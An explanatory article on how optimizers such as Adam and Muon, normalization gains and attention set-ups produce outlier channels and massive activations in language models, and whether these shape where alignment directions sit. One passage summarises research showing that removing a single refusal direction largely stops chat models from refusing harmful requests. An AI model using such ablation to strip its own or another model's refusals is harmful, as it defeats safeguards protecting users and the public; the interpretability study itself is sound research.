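# How optimizer and architecture choices affect where alignment behaviours sit inside a language model

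## What are channels, directions and outliers?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass every token through a long stack of layers. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then give it further training, called alignment training, so that it behaves as they want, for instance by refusing to help with a crime. In both stages, a rule called the optimizer uses the model's errors to set the size of each small change to its weights.

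Researchers have found that some trained behaviours, especially refusal, correspond to simple patterns in a finished model's internal numbers. They have also found that a handful of these numbers are enormous, often thousands of times larger than a typical one, and that the way developers build and train the model affects whether they appear. These findings may be connected: the behaviours may be concentrated in the parts of the network where the enormous numbers occur, or mostly outside them. To test this, we first need to define channels, directions and outliers.

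### The residual stream

A transformer carries each token through its layers as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the residual stream. Each place in the list is a channel. LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta, has 4,096 channels.

Every layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write in essentially this form:

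new x = x + F(norm(x))

Here x is the residual stream, norm is a rescaling step and F is the block.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's rescaled vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores the token's query against its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The token receives the weighted average of the corresponding values. A model runs many copies of this procedure, called heads, in parallel, and an output matrix writes their combined result back into the residual stream.

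The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It expands the token's vector to three or four times its width, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original width.

Since blocks only add, a large number written by an early block stays until a later block cancels it. For example, in Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the largest values to block 4, a feed-forward block. Block 62 then cancels them by writing nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

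The rescaling step is the normalization layer. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of the squared channel values) and then multiplies each channel by its own learned factor, called the gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average across channels before dividing, and adds a learned offset at the end. As *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) points out, doubling the whole input of RMSNorm leaves its output unchanged, so the output depends only on the proportions between the input channels.

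A direction is a weighted combination of channels. A vector's value along a direction is the sum of its channel values, each multiplied by that channel's weight. In a toy model with two channels, the vector (3, 4) has a value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the direction with weights (0.6, 0.8). Along the direction with weights (1, 0), its value is 3, which is the value of the first channel. Every channel is therefore a direction, but most directions are spread over many channels, so someone who looked only at single channels would not see them.

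### Why no channel should be special

There is a good argument that the numbering of channels means nothing. We can rotate the residual stream, which in the toy model could turn (3, 4) into (5, 0). If we also apply a matching rotation to every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, the network computes exactly what it did before.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers with RMSNorm. Multiplying the token embeddings by a rotation matrix Q rotates the stream from the start. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before and its output is the old output, rotated. The matrix that reads this output now includes the reverse rotation, which undoes Q before any nonlinear function acts. The matrix that writes the block's result now includes Q, so the update is rotated in the same way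 as the stream it is added to. The network's last matrix undoes the rotation, so the predictions are unchanged.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated the weights of their own small model, which had a normalization layer with one gain for all channels. The rotations changed the test loss by less than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

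If the numbering of the channels is arbitrary, a learned feature should point in an arbitrary direction. In a stream of d channels, each channel would then carry about 1/√d of the feature's size, which is under 3 per cent for the 1,280-channel model that Elhage and colleagues used. No channel should stand out. If some do, something has given the stream a privileged basis, meaning a coordinate system whose axes behave differently from randomly chosen directions.

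Real transformers contain parts that break the symmetry. The most obvious are the per-channel gains. A gain of 2 on channel 5, for example, doubles that channel and leaves the others unchanged. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean singles out one more direction, the one with equal weight on every channel. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, which could in principle make some coordinates more convenient than others. Finally, Adam, the standard optimizer, scales the step for each weight separately, and Elhage and colleagues suspect this is the main cause of the asymmetry.

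Ashkboos and colleagues show that one can multiply the normalization gains into the next weight matrix and the mean subtraction into the previous one, after which the rotation leaves the model's output exactly unchanged. The gains therefore don't need to be separate parameters in a finished model. During training, however, each channel has its own gain, which the optimizer adjusts, so the gains could still influence where behaviours end up, even if the function the trained network computes has no preferred coordinates.

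The argument applies only to the residual stream. Attention keys and values have their own channels. Llama models rotate fixed pairs of query and key channels by an angle that depends on the token's position, so key channels are unequal by design.

### Outlier channels, massive activations and attention sinks

At least one channel stands out in nearly every model checked, contrary to the prediction that none would. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) plotted the residual stream of GPT-2 models and found a nearly perfect bell curve with a few extreme values far outside it. These values were in the same channels across tokens and layers.

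The usual definition of an outlier channel comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). In the vectors that enter the attention and feed-forward blocks, a channel counts as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 per cent or more of token positions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels. These values were up to 20 times larger than those in other channels. Setting the outlier channels to zero raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 600 to 1,000 per cent, while zeroing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1 per cent.

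A massive activation, by contrast, is a single extreme value at a particular token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) loosely define it as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four at a time. These were in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2.

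Massive activations act as constants whose values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear made the model unusable, but setting them to their averages left its perplexity on one standard text collection unchanged at 5.47.

Maximum activations vary widely among newer models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open checkpoints on the same 5,000 texts.

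| Model | Largest value | Median | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | Chen and colleagues |

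The medians are not quite comparable, because Chen and colleagues computed theirs within the token containing the peak, while the 2024 paper computed its medians over the whole hidden state. Under Chen and colleagues' stricter version of the test, 20 of the 24 checkpoints have massive activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails despite a peak of 7,968 because its other values at that token are also large, and three Qwen3.5 models fail because their peaks are low. The count of 20 may be slightly too high. The reported peak and median give a ratio of about 59 for Gemma-2-2B and about 742 for Qwen3.5-27B, so if these two models pass, they must do so at some other token.

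The size of a channel's values is also a poor guide to the channel's influence. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces massive activations of about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B to one fixed channel in the input of the feed-forward block that produces them. That channel averages about 8.8 at the tokens where the massive activations occur.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them was a massive-activation channel. Part of this follows from the definitions, since a channel that spikes at two tokens out of 4,096 cannot reach the 6 per cent of positions that an outlier channel needs unless it is also fairly large elsewhere. Because the two sets of channels are separate in both models, anyone who claims that a behaviour sits "in the outliers" has to say which kind. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*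 (2026) includes a table that translates terms between papers, at least one of which uses "outlier" for both.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, rather than a channel. It receives much of the attention even though it carries little information about the content. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average. These made up 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B version and 78 per cent in the 405B version.

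Massive activations and sinks tend to fall on the same tokens, and normalization explains how massive activations can lead to sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token has activations of 2,622 and 1,547 in two channels, and the root mean square over all 4,096 channels is about 48. Dividing by this reduces the two massive activations to 55 and 33, and an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.004. Ignoring the learned gains, the attention block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the first word was. It computes nearly the same key each time, and heads can learn queries that match this key. The section on normalization and attention discusses what heads gain from a sink. Massive activations are not necessary for sinks, though, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalization set-up and the sinks remained.

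### Kurtosis

Thresholds like 6 or 100 are arbitrary, so researchers also use kurtosis, which doesn't need one. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation. The fourth power gives rare large values a lot of weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

Suppose a stream has 100 channels, 99 of them at +1 or −1 in about equal numbers and one at 10. The mean is close to zero, so we can ignore it. The average square is (99 + 100)/100 = 1.99, and the average fourth power is (99 + 10,000)/100 = 100.99. Dividing 100.99 by 1.99² gives a kurtosis of about 25.5. Without the outlier, the same calculation gives 1. If the outlier grows from 10 to 20, kurtosis rises to about 64.

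Elhage and colleagues compute kurtosis across the channels of each token's vector and average over tokens. In a stream with no privileged basis the result should be 3, because the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a normal distribution. Their ordinary model scored far above 3. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, the value fell to almost exactly 3, which shows that the heavy tails depend on the coordinate system. They note that a value above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out.

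The formula for kurtosis varies between papers, so readers should check it before comparing results. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) first compute each channel's root mean square over many inputs, then take the ratio across channels. The result equals 1 when all channels are the same size and can rise as high as the number of channels. A kurtosis of 3 under this formula does not indicate a bell curve.

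### Why engineers ran into outliers

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The common 8-bit scheme divides the largest magnitude in a block of numbers by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every number in the block to the nearest multiple of that step.

If the largest value in the block is 1, the step is about 0.008 and a value of 0.05 rounds to roughly 0.047. If the block also contains a single 20, the step becomes 0.16 and 0.05 rounds to zero. If one channel contains LLaMA2-7B's 2,622, the step is more than 20 and every value below 10 in the other channels rounds to zero.

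Dettmers and colleagues measured how rounding affects trained models with outlier channels. At 13 billion parameters, rounding with one shared scale raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than a rounded model half the size. Giving each token its own scale only lowered this to 16.49, because an outlier channel is large at most tokens. A separate scale for each channel would keep the small channels accurate, but matrix multiplication sums products across channels, and the different scales can't be divided out after the sum. So they kept the few outlier channels in 16 bits and rounded the remaining 99.9 per cent of values, which brought perplexity back to 12.45.

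*QuaRot* (2024) offers another way to handle outliers, based on the rotation argument. It rotates a finished model before rounding it, which spreads each outlier over many channels without changing what the network computes. Dettmers's results also prompted Elhage and colleagues to ask why outliers line up with channels at all.

### Alignment directions

An alignment direction is a direction whose activation tracks a behaviour that alignment training targets. Refusal is the best-studied case, and the standard way to find its direction is simple subtraction. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and average the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. Do the same for harmless requests. The difference-in-means direction is

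r = (average over harmful prompts) − (average over harmless prompts)

In a toy model with three channels, subtracting an average of (1, 1, 1) from an average of (2, 5, 1) gives the direction r = (1, 4, 0). The second channel holds 16/17 of the squared length, about 94 per cent, so r is concentrated in that channel. A direction of (2.4, 2.4, 2.3) would have almost the same length but be spread almost evenly across the three channels.

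Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, they computed a candidate direction for every layer and every token of the chat template that follows the user's request. For each model, they kept the candidate that worked best on further prompts. Removing that one direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga.

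Subtraction affects massive activations and outlier channels differently. A massive activation is nearly the same on every prompt, so it mostly cancels, and it usually sits at an early token where Arditi and colleagues did not measure. An outlier channel is large at most tokens, including the ones they used. If such a channel averages 20 and differs by 5 per cent between harmful and harmless prompts, it contributes 1.0 to r. An ordinary channel that doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 contributes only 0.5. Outlier channels could therefore dominate an alignment direction without being especially informative about refusal, but this would need to be measured.

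### What "where" can mean

A behaviour can be located by layer, component or channel. Locating it by layer means finding the depth at which the direction appears and the depth at which changing it changes the behaviour. Locating it by component means finding which parts of the model write the direction to the residual stream. Embeddings, attention blocks and feed-forward blocks all write to the stream, any of which could supply the direction. Locating it by channel means measuring how the direction's weight is distributed over the numbered coordinates.

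Of the layers, blocks and channels involved in a behaviour, only the channels depend on the coordinate system. If we rotate a trained model as Ashkboos and colleagues do, refusal stays in the same layers and comes from the same blocks, but a direction that used one channel may now use all of them. Any claim about channels is therefore a claim about how training affected the coordinates.

The subject splits into two questions. The first is whether the choice of optimizer, normalization layers and attention mechanism makes outliers appear. The second is whether outliers, once present, determine which channels carry alignment directions.

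The magnitudes given so far cannot settle either question, because they come from finished models that differ in data, size and recipe. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-32B peaks at 35,328, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar total size that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward weights, peaks at 1,512. The survey has only two such pairs, and Chen and colleagues decline to call the difference causal. A controlled training run, which changes one choice and holds the rest fixed, is much better evidence, but researchers have mainly used such runs to test whether outliers appear. Even a firm answer to that question would not show where refusal sits, because a model can have channels with enormous values and still spread its refusal direction evenly over all its channels.

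## Does the optimizer create outlier channels?

In most small controlled training runs, the optimizer does create outlier channels. Models trained with Adam develop them, while the same models trained with an optimizer whose updates don't depend on the numbering of the channels usually develop few or none. But other parts of the model also matter. In a comparison of models with 1.4 billion parameters, replacing Adam in most of the network lowered the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, which is 0 for a bell curve) by only 13 per cent. It fell to about zero only after further changes to the normalization layers and the embeddings.

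### Three update rules

An optimizer starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error rises with each weight. We write g for the gradient on one batch of text, w for the weights, and η for the learning rate, which sets the overall size of the weight updates.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest rule:

new w = w − η × g

With momentum, SGD uses a running average of recent gradients in place of g.

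Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new w = w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up early in training to compensate. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Adam treats each weight separately. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's own gradient, so a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. AdamW, the usual variant, also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

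Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the running average of the matrix's gradient, G, and splits it into two orthogonal matrices U and V (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and a list of strengths Σ, called singular values. It then throws the strengths away, in the notation of Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*:

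G = U Σ Vᵀ → U Vᵀ

Muon brings every singular value of the update close to 1, so the strong and weak patterns in the gradient get steps of nearly equal size. It does this with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iteration.

### Which rules respect rotation

An optimizer is rotation equivariant if rotating the parameters before training and rotating them back afterwards gives the same result as training without the rotation. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that SGD has this property. If a rotation R turns the weights w into Rw, the gradient g becomes Rg. SGD with learning rate η then subtracts η × Rg, which is the original step rotated. Momentum preserves the property because the average of rotated gradients is the rotated average. Adam lacks the property because it squares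 and divides coordinate by coordinate, so its steps depend on which coordinates it uses.

An example with two weights shows that the direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). On the first step, Adam's corrected averages are just the gradient and its square, so it divides 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, and the step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 0). In the original axes that step is (0.6, 0.8), which points in a different direction from (1, 1).

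| Optimizer | Step for gradient (3, 4) | Step for gradient (5, 0) | Second step, rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Muon | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The table leaves out the learning rate and the minus sign. Muon treats the two numbers as a matrix with a single column. The matrix's only singular value is the length of that column, 5, which Muon sets to 1.

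The same holds for full-sized matrices. If we rotate the residual stream by Q, the gradient of a matrix that writes to the stream becomes QG = (QU) Σ Vᵀ. Since QU is still orthogonal, Muon's new step is QUVᵀ, which is the old step rotated. The same argument applies to a matrix that reads from the stream, except that the rotation acts on the other side.

Muon is equivariant under rotations of the residual stream, because they mix only whole rows or whole columns of a weight matrix. These are the rotations that matter for outlier channels. Muon is not equivariant under every rotation of the weights, since some mix individual entries. For example, if a two-by-two gradient has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Muon's step has 1 and 1 on the diagonal. A rotation that mixes individual entries could turn the 3 and 4 into 5 and 0. Muon's step, rotated back, would then have 0.6 and 0.8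 on the diagonal, as Adam's would.

The symmetry argument about the residual stream requires an equivariant optimizer. Suppose the optimizer is equivariant, the network computes the same function after a rotation, and the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Then the trained network is equally likely to end up in any orientation, so training cannot systematically favour any channel. Adam is not equivariant, so the argument does not apply to networks trained with it.

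That shows only that Adam could favour some channels, not that it makes a few of them enormous. In the two-number example, Adam evens out the coordinates, turning 3 and 4 into 1 and 1. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training produces outliers.

### Why Muon runs still contain Adam

Muon works only on matrices, so developers use Adam for parameters that are plain lists of numbers, such as the normalization gains, and usually for the embeddings as well. The recipe in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) is typical. It uses Muon for the attention and feed-forward matrices, and Adam for the embeddings, the output matrix and all one-dimensional parameters. Park and colleagues give a practical reason for using Adam for the embeddings, which is that these matrices are huge and orthogonalizing them reduced training speed by another 6 per cent.

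Each of these exceptions can reintroduce a preference for the channel basis. The embedding matrix writes the first vector into the residual stream, and Adam scales the matrix's updates channel by channel, so favoured channels can already be present in the input to the first block. The Muon-trained matrices then adapt to that input. An equivariant optimizer doesn't favour any coordinates, so it also has no tendency to remove an existing preference for some of them.

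The per-channel gains are a more basic problem. After a rotation, no list of per-channel gains can express the same operation. While a model trains with such gains, its parameterisation is therefore not symmetric under rotation, and even pure SGD could end up favouring some channels.

### Elhage and colleagues rule out two suspects

The first experiments looked for the cause of outlier channels by ruling out possible causes. Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual-stream channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those channels exceeded a magnitude of 6 at least once in a test batch of 128 sequences.

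LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outlier channels. Replacing it with a version that has a single gain for all channels and doesn't subtract the mean left the model performing as well as before, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. This rules out LayerNorm's channel-by-channel parts as the cause in that model, but not normalization itself, since the replacement still divides each vector by its size.

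The other possible cause was limited numerical precision. To test it, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every block applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and the reverse rotation when it writes back, so the blocks share one set of coordinates that differs from the stream's. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write has its own rotation, so no two parts of the network share coordinates.

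Both models trained about as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both. In the shared-rotation model, however, the heavy tails reappeared when the activations were expressed in the coordinates the blocks use, which are also the coordinates in which the weights are stored and Adam does its division. In the model with independent rotations, only small tails remained, mostly in early layers.

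So the outliers aligned with the optimizer's coordinates rather than the residual stream's, and they appeared only when many layers shared those coordinates. Elhage and colleagues describe the layers as "colluding". The effect of one block favouring channel 7 is small, but it adds up across sixty blocks that all favour it.

Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed outlier channels to Adam. They had not trained a model without it, and said that some unidentified mechanism might still be involved.

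### Replacing Adam with SGD

Training the same model with Adam and with SGD directly tests whether the optimizer creates outlier channels. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis exceeds 100 under Adam and stays near 0 under SGD with momentum. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only because the model is so small.

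Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a fuller comparison of optimizers on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They gave every model a single normalization gain and replaced the standard softmax with softmax-1, which lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one. The optimizers included RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the running average of the gradient, and OrthoAdam, their own rotated version of Adam.

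| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

Perhaps outliers develop only in good language models, and SGD avoids them because it trains transformers badly. This objection applies to the row for SGD without momentum, where perplexity is nearly 7 points worse than with Adam.

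The model trained using SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than the Adam model, with a kurtosis of only 5. It trained for eight times as long, and Adam might well have done better with the same number of steps. But the result does show that a model of this size can match the Adam model's perplexity without large outliers. He et al. also tested an image-classification network that SGD and Adam train about equally fast, and SGD again produced smaller outliers.

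Besides treating axes differently from Adam, SGD doesn't adapt step sizes, so layers with small gradients learn slowly. If outliers vanish under SGD, the cause might be the missing adaptation rather than the channel basis. Separating these explanations requires an optimizer that adapts step sizes as Adam does, but along other axes.

### Keeping Adam and rotating its axes

OrthoAdam is such an optimizer. Kaul and colleagues draw a random orthogonal matrix for each of the model's parameter tensors (its separate arrays of weights) and keep it fixed throughout training. At each step, they multiply the gradient by this matrix, run Adam as usual on the result, and rotate the step back before applying it. In the two-number example, OrthoAdam would always apply Adam to a rotated version of (3, 4). OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, but they are random and differ between tensors, so the layers share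 no axes on which large values could build up.

In the 130-million-parameter comparison, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3.0, with almost the same perplexity as Adam and no extra training steps. Together with the rotation runs by Elhage and colleagues, this is the best evidence that outliers line up with channels because of the axes along which Adam adapts its steps, not because the steps are adaptive.

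Rotating the coordinates in which Adam works also affects how it trains. Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with Adam under several kinds of rotation. One random rotation of the entire parameter space slowed training by 16 per cent. It also made Adam's squared-gradient averages more alike across coordinates, so its step sizes varied less. Some of Adam's advantage evidently depends on the ordinary coordinates. But rotations computed from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient made Adam faster than it was with no rotation, so the ordinary coordinates aren't the best available. In the runs by Kaul and colleagues, Adam and OrthoAdam reached nearly equal perplexities, which suggests that any loss of adaptivity was small.

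OrthoAdam worked this well only when combined with softmax-1. Kaul and colleagues trained longer runs with each change alone and with both. They measured kurtosis separately at the first token, where massive activations usually occur, and at all later tokens.

| 130M model | Change | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style | none | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 style | softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
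| GPT-2 style | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 style | both | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 style | none | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 style | softmax-1 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 style | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2 style | both | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2 rows, OrthoAdam removes most of the outliers that appear at every token but barely reduces the spike at the first token, while softmax-1 mainly reduces that spike. This suggests that outlier channels come from the optimizer and massive activations come from attention.

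The symmetry argument cannot explain the Llama results. In those models, OrthoAdam alone had no effect on the outliers, even at later tokens, and they disappeared only when the softmax was changed too. The models have a single normalization gain and OrthoAdam's axes are random, so any large vector should be spread across many channels, with a kurtosis near 3. Something in the set-up still concentrates large values in particular channels when attention uses the ordinary softmax.

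Per-channel gains also undo the benefit, as expected from the argument about gains. In the shorter comparison, OrthoAdam with ordinary RMSNorm gave a kurtosis of 380.9, higher than Adam's 230.4 with the same normalization. With both of their changes, Kaul and colleagues kept kurtosis at about 3 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, compared with 351.9 at later tokens in the standard version. The two models had essentially the same perplexity.

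### Learning rate, and rotations that the optimizer learns

He et al. studied this question by varying Adam's hyperparameters. They use their own formula for kurtosis, so their values are not comparable with those above.

Lower learning rates gave smaller outliers. In one set of runs, cutting the maximum rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 did this without slowing convergence. Raising Adam's ε also shrank them. When ε is large compared with √v, Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number and behaves more like SGD. In a 125-million-parameter model, increasing ε a thousandfold lowered the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same increase lowered peak kurtosis from over 600 to below 10 but slowed training considerably.

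They also tested optimizers that rotate the gradient before applying an adaptive rule. Shampoo, an older method, gathers statistics on how the rows and columns of each gradient matrix vary together. Its update is nearly equivalent to rotating the gradient into axes computed from those statistics, applying a rule to each coordinate separately, and rotating back. SOAP does the same, with AdamW as the rule. Unlike OrthoAdam, which uses random axes, SOAP computes its axes from the gradients, so rotating the residual stream rotates those axes too.

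On the 125-million-parameter model, switching from AdamW to SOAP at the same learning rate and ε cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. This result addresses the worry about weak optimizers better than the SGD result does, because SOAP trained a better model than AdamW. AdaFactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory, also produced smaller outliers when it ran in rotated axes, so the effect is not specific to AdamW.

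He and colleagues split the change in kurtosis at each training step into a part proportional to the learning rate and parts proportional to its higher powers. The higher-power parts accounted for most of the growth. Outliers may therefore come partly from taking large steps, which fits the effect of the learning rate. He and colleagues suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction between coordinate-by-coordinate optimizers and the usual placement of normalization layers, rather than from Adam alone.

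The later paper *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compares up to six optimizers on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using the ratio of the largest channel value to the median. Higher learning rates raised this ratio under every optimizer, not only Adam. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest. The Shampoo result is surprising because its axes rotate with the residual stream, and the experiments by He and colleagues suggest that such an optimizer should produce small outliers.

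The two studies may disagree partly because they measured in different places. The learning-rate comparison used the input to the model's last matrix, whereas He and colleagues averaged over layers and found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur near the end. The models also had per-channel gains. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that any optimizer with rotated axes will give a model without outliers.

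Vlassis and colleagues also found that outlier measures did not predict how accurate a model remains after rounding to 4 bits. When they trained 760-million-parameter models to the same loss and then rounded them, average accuracy was 59.3 per cent for Shampoo, 59.2 for AdamW and 50.0 for Muon, the optimizer with the smallest outliers. High accuracy after rounding is therefore weak evidence that a model has no outliers.

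### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Muon is the optimizer of most practical interest because it trains well. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared it with AdamW on small language and vision models, starting from matched weights. Muon had lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons, but AdamW was still ahead on language when the two were compared by training time instead of data.

Park and colleagues used Muon in the largest controlled experiment on outliers. Their method, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, makes three changes to a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters. First, Muon trains the matrices inside the layers. Second, each normalization layer has a single gain instead of one per channel. Third, a learned matrix called the embedding projection sits between the embeddings, which Adam still trains, and the residual stream. A similar matrix sits before the output matrix. Both added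 matrices start as rotations. After training, developers can multiply them into the embeddings and the output matrix, so the finished model has the usual structure.

To separate the effects, they trained six versions on 100 billion tokens each.

| Layer matrices | Embeddings | Gains | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | per channel | no | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | per channel | no | 1,575.12 |
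| Muon | Adam | per channel | yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Muon | per channel | no | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | single | no | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | single | yes | 0.04 |

The usual Muon recipe, with Adam on the embeddings, barely reduced kurtosis. Extending Muon to the embeddings removed most of what remained, which supports the idea that Adam-trained embeddings carry the channel basis into the rest of the network. But kurtosis was still very large, at 361, and that model still had per-channel gains. Replacing those gains with a single gain had the biggest effect of any one change to the Muon model. Only the full combination kept kurtosis near zero throughout training. Park and colleagues conclude that once outliers start to form anywhere in the network, they spread through all of it.

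The full version performed about as well as the Adam model, averaging 41.4 on ten benchmarks against 41.5, with slightly lower perplexity (11.2 against 11.4).

No run used Adam for the layer matrices together with the single gain and the embedding projection, so we can't tell from the table how much Muon contributes once the other two changes are in place. Experiments by Kaul and colleagues suggest that it contributes a good deal, since Adam with a single gain still gave a kurtosis of 140, but their models were less than a tenth of the size. No run used Muon on the embeddings together with a single gain either. That combination would be a clean test of the symmetry argument, which predicts a kurtosis near zero even without the projection.

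Park and colleagues then trained the full version on one trillion tokens, ten times as many as before, and kurtosis stayed low throughout. After rounding to 4 bits, this model averaged 35.7 on the ten benchmarks. An Adam-trained model of the same size and training length averaged 26.5, and many of its multiple-choice scores were close to chance. Muon ran at 97.9 per cent of Adam's speed and Shampoo at 75.5 per cent, so they considered Muon the only practical choice at this scale.

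The Adam model had massive activations at delimiter tokens and similar positions, and the outlier-safe model had none, but both had attention sinks. In the Adam model's sink heads, the large values in the queries and keys were concentrated in a few channels, while in the outlier-safe model they were spread over many. The optimizer and architecture therefore affect how many channels the model uses to produce a sink.

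### What to expect from large Muon-trained models

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon. In the usual setup it describes, AdamW still trains the embeddings, the output matrix and the scalar parameters. Park and colleagues got an excess kurtosis of 1,575 with a similar setup, so large Muon-trained models probably have outlier channels unless their developers also changed the gains and the embeddings.

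*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) measured how evenly activation magnitude is spread across channels in models pretrained with AdamW and with Muon. The measure is 1 when all channels have the same magnitude and, in a wide model, close to zero when only one channel is nonzero. Activations were much less even in the AdamW models, especially at the inputs to layers. This is expected if AdamW produces more outlier channels, but the measure also falls when many channels are close to zero, so a lower value does not necessarily mean more outliers.

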